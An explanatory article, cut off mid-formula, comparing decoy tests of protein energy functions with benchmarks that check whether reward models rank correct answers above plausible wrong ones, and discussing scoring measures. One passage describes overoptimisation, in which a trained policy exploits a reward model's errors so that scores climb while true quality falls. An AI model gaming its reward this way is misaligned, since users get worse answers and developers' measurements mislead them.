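# Decoy-set validation of reward models: testing whether a scorer ranks true answers above plausible wrong ones

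## What is a decoy test, and what do protein scoring functions and reward models have in common?

A decoy test checks a scoring function by mixing the known answer to a problem with plausible wrong ones, called decoys, and seeing whether the function gives the true answer the best score. Protein scientists have tested energy functions this way since the 1980s, as part of the effort to predict how proteins fold. Developers of large language models now use the same design to test reward models. A reward model is a learned function that scores a response to a prompt, and developers use its scores to select responses or to train the model that writes them. "Scorer" here means any function that scores candidates, whether they are folds or sentences. A decoy test is different from the "decoy effect" in consumer psychology, in which an unattractive third option changes how people choose between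 two others.

### A protein and a triangle

Ubiquitin is a small protein of 76 amino acids whose folded shape is known from X-ray crystallography. Park and Levitt (1996), in *Energy Functions that Discriminate X-ray and Near-native Folds from Well-constructed Decoys*, generated 35,650 other shapes, or decoys, for the same chain by computer, then calculated the energy of every shape with six functions. A lower energy should mean a better fold. Two of the functions ranked the real structure first. Another ranked it 22,527th, behind 63% of the decoys. That function used the same table of attractions between amino acids as one of the two successful ones, but it switched each attraction on or off at a cutoff distance instead of varying it smoothly.

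The language-model example comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,865 prompts for testing reward models. One prompt gives the angles of a triangle as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. One response works through the definitions and correctly answers "acute scalene". Three others answer "obtuse". Two of these state that 80° is more than 90°, and the third quotes the correct definition of an obtuse triangle but misapplies it. A reward model passes the item if it scores the correct response above all three decoys.

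Park and Levitt had a practical reason for testing a scorer on decoys rather than in use. A program that predicts folds combines an energy function, a search procedure and a simplified model of the chain, and when a prediction failed, researchers could rarely tell which part had caused the failure. A decoy test removes the search and tests the scorer on its own. Malik and colleagues add that with a good benchmark, developers can compare reward models without a full training run for each.

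Researchers still use the protein version of the test. *Assessing Molecular Contacts Using Atom Environments Described by Ranked Lists* (Dreano, Legehar and colleagues, 2026) compared five scorers on 200 proteins with 300 decoys each. The best scorer ranked the real structure first for 90.3% of the proteins, and the weakest did so for 21.0%.

### Why the native structure should have the lowest energy

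The native structure of a protein is the folded shape that experimenters find. The idea that this shape should have the lowest energy goes back to the biochemist Christian Anfinsen. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, describe "Anfinsen's dogma" as the claim that a protein folds so as to minimise its free energy, which depends on its amino acid sequence and its arrangement in space. Anyone who knew the exact free energy function could, in principle, predict a protein's structure by searching for the arrangement with the lowest free energy.

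Nobody has it in a form that a computer can evaluate cheaply for a whole protein. Free energy also depends on how much the molecule moves and how disordered it is, as Park and Levitt point out, so it is not a simple function of where the atoms are. Researchers therefore write approximations. One common recipe starts from a database of known structures and counts how often each pair of amino acid types touches:

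$$e_{ij} = -\ln\left(\frac{n_{ij}}{n_{ij}^{\text{exp}}}\right)$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of contacts between types $i$ and $j$ in the database, and $n_{ij}^{\text{exp}}$ is the number expected from random mixing. A pair that touches twice as often as chance gets an energy of about −0.69, and a pair that touches half as often gets about +0.69. The energy of a fold is the sum over all its contacts. The logarithm comes from statistical physics, where the probability of a state with energy $E$ is proportional to $\exp(-E/kT)$, and $kT$ represents temperature. The function needs testing because this method doesn't guarantee that the native structure will have the lowest energy.

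There is also a physical argument that the native structure should have clearly lower energy than the alternatives. A chain with a random sequence would usually have many quite different shapes at almost the same energy. Schafer, Kim and colleagues (2018) argue in *Learning To Fold Proteins Using Energy Landscape Theory* that evolution has selected sequences whose native contacts are on average stronger than the accidental contacts of misfolded shapes, so the energy slopes towards the native structure like a funnel. They tune their own energy functions to imitate this by maximising the energy gap between native and misfolded structures, divided by the spread of energies among the misfolded ones.

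An energy function in this loose sense need not contain any physics. Roney and Ovchinnikov used AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts protein structures, as a scorer. By "energy" they mean a function that has its optimum near the native structure and broadly tracks how likely a sequence is to adopt a given shape. Developers want something close to this from a reward model.

### Reward models, judges and policies

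In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model that acts. A language model's actions are its responses, so the policy here is the language model whose responses the reward model scores. The reward model is usually a second language model with a small addition. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the standard design as a transformer with a "head" that turns its internal representation of the last token into a single number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, adds a linear predictor to the last hidden layer of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters, and trains the result on human preferences.

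The training data are pairs. For each prompt $x$ there is a response $y^+$ that the annotator preferred and a response $y^-$ that the annotator rejected. Developers then fit the scores $r$ with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x,y^+))}{\exp(r(x,y^+)) + \exp(r(x,y^-))}$$

The left side is the probability that $y^+$ wins the comparison. It is 50% when the two scores are equal, 73% when $y^+$ leads by one point, and 95% when it leads by three. Training adjusts the reward model to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible, which raises the preferred response's score and lowers the rejected one's.

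The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, so scores of 6 on one prompt and 4 on another do not show which response is better. Decoy tests avoid this problem because they compare candidates for the same prompt or, with proteins, the same sequence.

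Protein scientists train scorers in a similar way. *Sorting protein decoys by machine-learning-to-rank* uses search engines' document-ranking methods to order decoys by their similarity to the native structure. Those labels come from geometry, while preference labels are more subjective. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A reward model can fit such labels very well and still rank a confident wrong answer first. A decoy test with independently checked answers can catch this, but a test on more preferences from the same annotators may not.

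A judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade or compare responses. It can explain its judgment in words as well as give a score. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts on each judge, one asking it to pick the best of four responses and one asking it to rate a single response, and reported the better result. The choice of prompt also matters for training, because an algorithm that needs a score for every response cannot directly use a judge that only picks a winner.

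Scorers have two main uses. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses to a prompt and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Malik and colleagues used 16 responses in their experiments. The policy itself does not change. In reinforcement learning it does: the policy writes responses, the scorer scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy $\pi$ then maximises

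$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward. The second measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, start from the known solution to this problem:

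$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The rest has the same form as $\exp(-E/kT)$ in physics, with reward in place of negative energy and $\beta$ in place of temperature. At low $\beta$, as at low temperature, small differences in score have a large effect. If the reference model finds two responses equally likely and their rewards differ by one point, the ideal policy at $\beta = 1$ favours the higher-scored one by about 2.7 to 1. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value Malik and colleagues used in most of their training runs, the ratio is nearly 500 million to 1. If the scorer ranks the pair wrongly, the policy favours the worse response by that same ratio.

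### The correspondence

| Protein structure prediction | Language models |
|---|---|
| Amino acid sequence | Prompt |
| Native structure | True answer |
| Misfolded decoy | Wrong response |
| Energy (lower is better) | Negative reward |
| Choosing one model from a large pool | Best-of-N sampling |
| Conformational search | Policy training |

The match between energy and negative reward is a matter of mathematics. The other rows are analogies, and some hold better than others.

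CASP, a community experiment in which researchers predict unpublished protein structures every two years, includes a task much like best-of-N. In the 2024 round, one group supplied about 8,040 computed models for each of many proteins, and other groups had to pick out the most accurate. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, report how far the chosen models fell short of the best available ones for single-chain proteins, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. The median shortfall was about 0.05 for the best independent scorers and about 0.02 for AlphaFold2's own confidence estimates.

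The comparison in the last row of the table is looser. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, treat selection among samples, search and step-by-step refinement as different procedures for minimising one energy. They describe fine-tuning as building that energy into the model, so that the developer does the search once, during training, rather than for every prompt. A conformational search produces only a structure and has to start again for each protein.

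Scoring and searching are separate abilities in both fields, and a decoy test measures only scoring. Roney and Ovchinnikov found that AlphaFold predicted structures poorly without information from related proteins, with an average similarity to the native structure of 0.408 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. When given ready-made decoys for the same proteins, still without that information, it ranked them almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.925 between its score and their true quality. Schafer and colleagues call recognition of the native structure the most forgiving version of the prediction problem, since the right answer is already in the list. When a user samples 16 responses to a hard question, however, all 16 may be wrong.

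### Where the comparison strains

Experiments determine a protein's native structure, which is nearly unique at the resolution of crystallography. However, Kryshtafovych and colleagues note that many proteins have several functional states and that long stretches of others have no settled shape. Experimental structures also contain small errors, and for three targets in the 2024 round, comparison with computed models suggested corrections. A tester can leave such proteins out of a decoy set and still have plenty left. Prompts, though, often lack a single right answer. "Name a color of the rainbow", another item from *RewardBench 2*, has seven, and a request for advice or a poem may have none that everyone accepts.

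Protein scientists can also say how wrong a decoy is. The usual measure is the root-mean-square deviation, or RMSD. The researcher lays one structure over the other as closely as possible, measures the distance between each pair of matching atoms, and computes

$$\text{RMSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert r_i^a - r_i^b \rVert^2}$$

where $r_i^a$ and $r_i^b$ are the positions of atom $i$ in the two structures and $N$ is the number of atoms. The result is a kind of average distance in ångströms, or ten-billionths of a metre, with extra weight on large deviations. Park and Levitt counted a shape as native-like if it lay within 4 Å of the X-ray structure, and 48 of the ubiquitin decoys did. RMSD has its faults. In the set that Dreano and colleagues used, it covers one atom per amino acid along the backbone and ignores the side chains. Still, two laboratories with the same coordinates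 and the same atoms will get the same number.

Text has no equally objective measure of distance from the correct answer. Changing "acute" to "obtuse" in the correct solution to the triangle problem makes it wrong, while rewording the whole solution can leave it right. Graders can count errors or rate their severity, but then the test relies on the kind of human or machine judgement it was meant to check.

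The most important difference is that a protein's native structure does not depend on the scorer. Ubiquitin folds the same way whatever energy function a laboratory writes down. A search program will often find false minima, shapes to which a flawed function assigns lower energy than the native structure, and Schafer and colleagues recommend collecting these as decoys. The researcher can still check the search against the crystal structure. Policy training, however, changes the model that people go on to use. The policy learns from the scorer's mistakes as readily as from its correct scores, and it can end up writing responses unlike any in the decoy set. If training goes far enough, true quality stops rising or falls while the score keeps climbing, which researchers call overoptimisation.

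## How did protein scientists build decoy sets, and what did the tests show?

Before researchers built decoys by computer, they used the folds of other proteins to test energy functions. In this procedure, called threading, a program lays a protein's sequence along the backbone of every structure in a database and calculates the energy each time. The function passes if the sequence's own structure gets the lowest energy. Researchers mainly used threading to predict structures, since a new protein may fold like one already in the database.

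Folds borrowed from other proteins are useful as wrong answers because they are real structures, so a function can't reject them for being badly built. But Park and Levitt cite a 1994 analysis by Kocher, Rooman and Wodak, which found that known structures were a poor challenge for many energy functions. The likely reason is that a sequence laid along an unrelated protein's fold will often put oily amino acids at the surface and charged ones in the core, which even a crude function can detect. When Park and Levitt ran almost identical functions on their own decoys, the native structure stood out from the wrong ones by far fewer standard deviations than in the threading tests.

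### Four requirements for decoys

Park and Levitt set four requirements for a decoy set.

1. It must include structures close to the native one. A prediction program will almost never produce the exact native structure, so a useful function has to recognise a shape that is nearly right.
2. Apart from the overall fold, the decoys must resemble real proteins in every respect. If they were all looser than real proteins, for example, a function could pass by measuring compactness alone.
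3. The decoys must be diverse enough to sample all the ways the chain could be arranged. A function may reject one family of wrong folds and still give a very low energy to another.
4. There must be many of them. Ranking the native structure first among 100,000 shapes is much harder than ranking it first among 100, and a large set is more likely to expose a rare error.

Levitt's earlier decoy sets, from 1983 and 1992, were small and not varied enough. Hinds and Levitt had listed every possible shape on a diamond-like lattice, but the lattice was so coarse that the shapes were 5 to 7 Å from the native structure.

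### Ten flexible residues, a million shapes

Park and Levitt chose eight proteins of 54 to 76 residues, as the amino acids in a chain are called. They kept these eight out of the database of 232 structures that supplied the statistics for their energy functions. They then simplified each chain to one point per residue and allowed each residue only four conformations, meaning four settings of the angles at which the backbone turns. Even the smallest protein still had about $5 \times 10^{30}$ possible shapes, so they let only ten residues move:

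$$4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$$

Park and Levitt wrote a procedure to choose those ten residues. It divided each protein into five or six nearly straight segments and put the flexible residues in the loops between them, because a hinge in the middle of a helix would make the chain collide with itself as it turned. Early in the project they had picked hinges at random, and too many of the resulting shapes clashed or sprawled. With the hinges in the loops, every decoy keeps the helices and strands of the native structure but packs them together differently.

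The remaining residues kept the conformations they had in the four-state model's closest fit to the X-ray structure. That fit differed from the X-ray structure by 1.92 Å on average. Starting from it ensured that some decoys would be near misses. Park and Levitt did this with eight different sets of four conformations, which gave about 8.4 million shapes per protein.

Two filters removed most of these. The first discarded any shape whose radius of gyration, a measure of how far the chain spreads from its centre, was above $3n^{1/3}$ Å for a protein of $n$ residues. For 64 residues the limit is 12 Å. The second discarded shapes with too many pairs of residues closer than 3.5 Å. A short minimisation then pushed apart any residues that still overlapped, moving each as little as possible. This left between 35,650 and 199,943 decoys per protein, of which between 48 and 437 were within 4 Å of the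 native structure.

### What the energy functions got right and wrong

Park and Levitt tested six scoring functions on the eight proteins. The native structure ranked first in only 4 of the 48 function-protein pairs, and no function was consistent across proteins. One that scored the distances between residues ranked the native structure first for two proteins but 12,277th for the smallest protein.

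Park and Levitt then added the functions in pairs, dividing each energy by its standard deviation so that neither function would dominate. The best pair consisted of two contact functions whose attractions vary smoothly with distance. One, labeled MJ, follows the method of Miyazawa and Jernigan, and the other, labeled HL, follows that of Hinds and Levitt. The table gives the ranks and lists proteins by their codes in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures, where ubiquitin is 1ubq.

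| Protein | Decoys | Native rank, MJ | Native rank, HL | Native rank, sum | Best near-native rank, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4rxn | 187,298 | 49 | 324 | 1 | 32 |
| 4pti | 179,339 | 286 | 5,074 | 3 | 229 |
| 1r69 | 199,943 | 77 | 222 | 1 | 75 |
| 2cro | 197,572 | 160 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 1sn3 | 134,456 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 17 |
| 1ctf | 159,340 | 2 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| 3icb | 188,767 | 1,327 | 32 | 1 | 42 |
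| 1ubq | 35,650 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The sum works because the two functions make different mistakes. MJ measures energy relative to an unfolded chain in water, so almost every contact lowers the energy, and the function strongly favours burying oily residues. The wrong shapes it scored well were often compact and protein-like, but had several small oily clusters instead of a real protein's single core. HL measures energy relative to a random compact mixture, and many of its mistakes were loosely packed. Few wrong shapes scored well on both. Park and Levitt tried all fifteen pairs on the same eight proteins, so the best pair's seven first places out of eight probably overstate its accuracy a little. But two other pairs got six and five first places, so the improvement was not a fluke of one combination.

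The lowest-energy decoys also explained some of the worst failures. The minimisation could not untangle knotted chains, which pack more contacts into a small space than a real protein can. A function that switches each attraction on or off at a cutoff distance counts all of these contacts in full. The on-off version of MJ, which ranked ubiquitin's native structure 22,527th, was especially vulnerable because it treats nearly all contacts as favourable. These decoys broke the second requirement, but they made the test harder for a bad reason, since a simple check for knots would have removed them.

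Near-native shapes were harder to find than the native structure. With the sum of MJ and HL, a researcher would have had to look through between 4 and 229 of the top-ranked decoys to reach one within 4 Å. Park and Levitt calculate that their good pairs found such shapes about a hundred times more often than chance. Even so, energy had little overall relationship to RMSD. Some decoys less than 2 Å from the X-ray structure had clearly higher energies than it did, partly because some side chains pointed out of the protein instead of into it. Park and Levitt concluded that most of the functions were too sensitive to small changes in geometry. This matters because a program that predicts folds needs a function that still works when the shape is slightly wrong.

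### Searching without the answer

Park and Levitt's decoys all started from the X-ray structure, which nobody has when predicting an unknown fold. In *An Improved Protein Decoy Set for Testing Energy Functions*, Tsai, Bonneau and colleagues (2003) added a fifth requirement, that the search that produces the decoys must not use information from the native structure. Researchers can immediately use a function that does well on such decoys for prediction, because it has already been tested on the kind of candidates that a real search produces. Tsai and colleagues also warn that when all the decoys are distortions of the native structure, energy and RMSD can appear well correlated because of how the set was made.

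Tsai and colleagues' set covers 78 proteins of 25 to 87 residues, compared with eight proteins in Park and Levitt's, so that developers would be less likely to tune a function to a few folds. They made the decoys with Rosetta, a prediction program that starts with a fully extended chain and repeatedly replaces short segments with fragments from known structures, first nine residues at a time and then three. Rosetta accepts or rejects each change according to its own energy function. The team ran it 1,000 times for each protein and then added side chains.

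The fifth requirement conflicts with the first, because a blind search often fails to get close to the native structure, and a set without near misses can't show whether a function would recognise one. Tsai and colleagues therefore ran many more searches and kept only the results closest to the native structure, about 400 per protein. They admit this breaks their rule "to some extent". Each search was still blind, and they used the native structure only to decide which results to keep.

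A strength of this compromise is that the near and distant decoys all came from the same program, so a function can't tell them apart by how they were made. But the selection makes near misses more common in the set than in an ordinary run of Rosetta, so it is easier to find one by luck. Selection also could not supply near misses that Rosetta never produced, and for 24 of the 78 proteins, even the enlarged set has no decoy within 4 Å.

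Tsai and colleagues also found that a combination of terms worked better than the best single one. They took the 15% of decoys with the lowest energy and counted how many were also among the 15% closest to the native structure. The overlap was 1.61 times the level expected by chance for the best single all-atom term and 1.86 times for a weighted sum of several terms, although they had fitted the weights to these same decoys. In a fairer test, they used 100,000 new decoys per protein, with no extra near misses, selected 1,000 by energy, grouped similar shapes together and took the centres of the five largest groups. This worked better than starting from 1,000 random decoys, but worse than starting from the 1,000 closest to the native structure. As in 1996, the functions were better at recognising the native structure than at picking the best of the imperfect ones.

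The accuracy of the true answers also affected the results. Some of the 78 native structures came from X-ray crystallography and others from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which usually determines atomic positions less precisely. On a measure of hydrogen bonding along the backbone, the X-ray structures scored 3.11 standard deviations better than the average decoy, while the NMR structures scored 0.24 better. A scoring function can therefore fail a decoy test because the native structure is inaccurate.

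### AlphaFold as a scorer

The functions in these tests were sums of a few terms that researchers had written down. AlphaFold's scoring is learned, and researchers have to extract it from a program designed to predict structures. *An integrative approach to protein sequence design through multiobjective optimization* describes how AF2Rank, Roney and Ovchinnikov's method, does this. The user gives AlphaFold the protein's sequence and supplies the decoy as a template, a structure it can use as a starting point. The user first deletes the template's side chains and blanks out its sequence, leaving only the shape of the backbone, and gives no information about related proteins. AlphaFold then predicts a structure, and the decoy's score is

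$$\text{score} = \text{pLDDT} \times \text{pTM} \times \text{TM}(\text{decoy}, \text{output})$$

Here pLDDT and pTM are AlphaFold's estimates of its output's local and overall accuracy, and the last factor measures how similar the output is to the decoy. All three run from 0 to 1. A decoy scores highly if AlphaFold's output keeps the decoy's shape and has high estimated accuracy. If the backbone doesn't suit the sequence, AlphaFold may change the shape or its accuracy estimates may be low, either of which lowers the score.

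Roney and Ovchinnikov tested how well AlphaFold ranks decoys, using 133 native structures with thousands of Rosetta decoys each. AlphaFold's scores had a rank correlation of 0.925 with the decoys' true quality, compared with 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a neural network trained to estimate accuracy, and 0.760 for Rosetta's energy function. The three methods differed much less in the quality of the decoys they ranked first. AlphaFold's top-ranked decoys had an average similarity to the native structure of 0.933, compared with 0.917 for DeepAccNet's and 0.901 for Rosetta's.

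A learned scorer may also have been trained on the correct answers. AlphaFold was trained on the Protein Data Bank, the usual source of native structures in decoy sets. Some proteins can switch between two folds, and *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* attributes AlphaFold's predictions for them to structures it memorised in training. Removing side chains from the template does not solve the problem, because AlphaFold may be able to recall a structure from the sequence alone.

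### Blind tests at CASP

CASP reduces this risk by using proteins whose structures are not yet public. *Estimation of model accuracy in CASP13* (Cheng, 2019) reports that CASP has had a separate category for estimating the accuracy of other groups' models since 2006. In the 2018 round, 52 groups entered it. The candidates are predictions and do not include the native structure, so CASP tests how well a scorer chooses among imperfect shapes, an ability the older functions lacked.

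In the 2024 round, CASP16, groups chose five models from each large pool generated with AlphaFold2. In *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16*, Fadini, Studer and Read (2025) looked at the best choice any group made for each target. On average, that model's true rank in the pool was 147th by overall shape, or 62nd by how well the chains of a complex fitted together. These ranks somewhat understate the scorers' performance, since some pools contained many nearly identical models. For ten targets on each measure, at least one group picked the best model in the pool.

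Independent scorers beat AlphaFold2's own confidence estimates on some types of target but not others. CASP's *EMA Analysis* reports a penalty that combines several measures of accuracy over all five choices, with the best group on each target getting 0 and the worst getting 1. On single proteins, the best group averaged 0.293, and AlphaFold2's pLDDT came eleventh with 0.408. Fadini and colleagues found that, by this measure, most groups did better than AlphaFold2's estimates on single proteins and on complexes of identical chains. On complexes of different proteins, AlphaFold2's estimates beat the independent groups.

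The most consistent group across all target types, SHORTLE, scored models with statistical potentials rather than deep learning. These were much like the scoring functions of the 1990s, and the group compared the results with those for 6,000 high-resolution structures.

Another old idea, consensus scoring, did well in a separate task in which groups estimated the accuracy of models of protein complexes. The assessors' baseline scored each model by its average similarity to all the other models of the same target, and only a few groups beat it. Because this score measures agreement among the models, it favours errors that most of them share, and it can't assess a model on its own.

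Prediction programs have become better at judging their own models. The AlphaFold 3 server rose to second place among CASP16 groups when assessors counted only the model that each group considered its best. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* attributes the rise to the server's better ranking of its own models. In CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026), the organisers describe such self-estimates as consistently reliable. For the 2026 round, they dropped single proteins from the independent scoring task but kept the interfaces in protein complexes. However, *Highly Accurate Estimation of the Fold Accuracy of Protein Structural Models*, which presents a new scorer for single structures, calls the lack of rigorous independent methods a critical bottleneck.

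毛 and 杨 (2026) report an early result from the 2026 round in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. According to the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, its joint team with Nankai University ranked first in accuracy estimation on all three sets of models. The team's prediction system also relies on scoring to select among candidates that it generates with several prediction programs.

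### Ranking native structures in 2026

Researchers still run the older kind of test, with the native structure in the pool, alongside CASP. Dreano and colleagues compared five scorers this way, and a neural network did best. Their own much simpler score came close behind, ranking the native structure first for 85.5% of proteins, compared with 57.0% for the best of three established statistical functions. The new score checks whether each atom's three nearest neighbours outside its own part of the chain lie at the distances most common in known structures.

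The new score is very sensitive to small displacements. About 80% of the decoys scored at least one standard deviation below the native structure, and this held even for decoys with an RMSD close to zero. The other four scorers gave most decoys within 2 Å nearly the same score as the native structure. Some of the decoys with a tiny RMSD may have misplaced side chains, which the RMSD in this set does not measure, so their low scores are not necessarily mistakes. But the new score also depended much less on RMSD over the whole range, so it is less useful for judging which of two wrong structures is closer to the native one. Researchers choosing among predicted models need that comparison, because the native structure is not among them.

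## What should a decoy test measure, and how many decoys does it need?

A scorer can be good at finding the true answer and bad at ordering the wrong ones, so the result of a decoy test depends on which measure the tester uses. Six measures are in common use. To see how they differ, suppose a prompt asks for a long calculation. One response is correct, and nine decoys contain between one and nine errors. Two scorers rate all ten responses from 0 to 100.

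| Response | Errors | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Decoy 1 | 1 | 85 | 60 |
| Decoy 2 | 2 | 45 | 15 |
| Decoy 3 | 3 | 50 | 5 |
| Decoy 4 | 4 | 40 | 75 |
| Decoy 5 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| Decoy 6 | 6 | 25 | 65 |
| Decoy 7 | 7 | 30 | 10 |
| Decoy 8 | 8 | 20 | 70 |
| Decoy 9 | 9 | 15 | 55 |

### Six measures

Let $s_0$ be the true answer's score and $s_1, \dots, s_N$ the scores of the $N$ decoys. Pairwise accuracy is the share of decoys that the true answer outscores:

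$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of decoys with } s_j < s_0}{N}$$

Top-1 accuracy is stricter. An item counts as 1 if $s_0$ is higher than every decoy's score and as 0 otherwise. The reciprocal rank is a compromise between the two:

$$\text{reciprocal rank} = \frac{1}{\text{rank of the true answer}}$$

Reciprocal rank is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth. A benchmark reports the average of each measure over all its items, and the average reciprocal rank is called mean reciprocal rank.

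The native Z-score uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. It is the distance between the true answer and the average decoy, in standard deviations of the decoys' scores:

$$Z = \frac{s_0 - \bar{s}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the decoys' scores. Protein scientists usually compute the Z-score from energies, so for them a good one is negative.

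Enrichment and rank correlation measure how well a scorer orders the decoys, so the tester has to know how wrong each decoy is. For enrichment, Tsai and colleagues compared the best 15% of decoys by score with the best 15% by true quality. With any fraction $q$ in place of 15%, the formula is

$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{\text{number in both groups}}{q \times q \times N}$$

The denominator is the overlap that chance would produce. With only nine decoys a third is more practical than 15%, and chance then gives an overlap of one. Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole order:

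$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between decoy $j$'s rank by score and its rank by quality. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one.

| Measure | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 89% | 100% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 0 | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.5 | 1 |
| Z-score | 2.11 | 1.43 |
| Enrichment (best third) | 3 | 0 |
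| Rank correlation | 0.97 | −0.18 |

Scorer B does better on the first three measures and Scorer A on the other three. A's one important mistake is scoring a response with a single error above the correct one. It otherwise puts the decoys in nearly the right order. B ranks the true answer first by five points but gives a score of 70 to a response with eight errors. If the correct response were missing from the pool, A would select the response with one error and B the one with four. The Z-score favours A because it measures the true answer's distance from the average decoy, although the true answer must outscore the highest-scoring decoy to rank first.

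Real energy functions show the same disagreement. The energy that Rosetta used to build Tsai and colleagues' decoys had an enrichment of 1.60, so it was fairly good at picking out the better ones. But its Z-score was poor, because the native structure's energy was 0.82 standard deviations above the decoy average. Rosetta had searched for shapes with low values of this energy, and nobody had minimized the native structure's energy in the same way. Backbone hydrogen bonding showed the reverse. It scored the native structure 1.16 standard deviations better than the average decoy, but its enrichment was 1.01, no better than chance.

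A tester should choose the measure based on how the scorer will be used. Top-1 accuracy suits a user who will keep one response from a pool that usually contains a correct one. If the pool often contains only imperfect candidates, as in CASP, enrichment or rank correlation is more informative.

### Pairwise accuracy and the ROC curve

Pairwise accuracy is related to an older measure used in medicine, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve shows how well a score separates two groups, such as diseased and healthy patients, by plotting the share of diseased patients above a threshold against the share of healthy patients above it, for every threshold. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explain that the area equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient scores higher than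 a randomly chosen healthy one. The proof makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. The Wilcoxon statistic, a standard tool for comparing two groups by rank, estimates the same probability.

In their example, a reader rated brain scans from 51 patients with a disease and 58 without on a five-point scale. That makes 2,958 pairs of one patient with the disease and one without. Scoring each correctly ordered pair as 1 and each tie as one half, then averaging over all pairs, gives an area of 0.893.

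If true answers replace diseased patients and decoys replace healthy ones, the area is the pairwise accuracy over all pairs of a true answer and a decoy, including pairs from different prompts. This matters for a reward model because its scores are comparable only within a prompt. Suppose the true answer scores 6 and the decoy 5 on one prompt, and the true answer scores 3 and the decoy 2 on another. The reward model orders both pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy within prompts is 100%. Pooling the scores adds two comparisons across prompts, and one is wrong because the second true answer scores below the first decoy. The area under the pooled curve is therefore only 0.75. To test whether a reward model can choose among responses to the same prompt, testers should calculate pairwise accuracy within each prompt and then average across prompts.

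The rule for ties can also change the result a great deal. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardMATH in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*. This benchmark places one correct solution to a maths problem among nine incorrect ones. They found that most language models they used as judges gave every solution the same score, and most judges outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero on the benchmark. RewardMATH requires the correct solution to score strictly higher than all the others, so a judge that always ties gets 0%. Under Hanley and McNeil's rule, the same judge would have a pairwise accuracy of 50%. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who doesn't know the rule could think the judge prefers wrong solutions if they see 0%, or that it is mediocre if they see 50%.

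### Chance levels and the cost of extra decoys

A scorer that assigns random scores ranks the true answer above any given decoy half the time. It ranks the true answer first in 25% of items with three decoys and 10% of items with nine. Its expected mean reciprocal rank with nine decoys is 0.29, the average of 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/10. Malik and colleagues chose three decoys instead of one partly because a lower chance level leaves more room between a random scorer and a strong one, which helps most in difficult domains where scores are low.

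Adding decoys to an item can only lower top-1 accuracy or leave it unchanged. In the invented example, Scorer A ranks one of the nine decoys above the true answer. It would pass eight times in nine if the test drew one decoy at random, two times in three if it drew three, and never if it used all nine. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cuts RewardMATH's nine incorrect solutions to one, drawn at random, for each of the 483 problems. This raises the chance level from 10% to 50%, so results from the two versions are not comparable.

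There is a simple bound on how far top-1 accuracy can fall. Suppose a scorer has a pairwise accuracy of 90% and the decoys for each item are independent draws from one pool. If the comparisons were independent too, the true answer would beat three decoys with probability $0.9^3$, or 73%, and nine with probability $0.9^9$, or 39%. But all the comparisons for an item involve the same true answer. One that has already beaten two decoys probably has a high score, so it is more likely than average to beat the third. In symbols, if $F(x)$ is the probability that a decoy scores below $x$, then

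$$\text{top-1 accuracy} = \mathbb{E}\left[F(s_0)^N\right] \ge \left(\mathbb{E}\left[F(s_0)\right]\right)^N = (\text{pairwise accuracy})^N$$

so 73% and 39% are the lowest values possible under these assumptions.

To get an actual value rather than a bound, the tester has to assume a shape for the scores. Psychologists solved this problem for experiments in which a listener hears several sounds and must say which one contains a faint signal. Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, assume that the signal and the distractors both produce normally distributed impressions with the same spread, and that the signal's average is higher by $d'$ standard deviations. With $M$ alternatives, including the signal, the probability of a correct choice is

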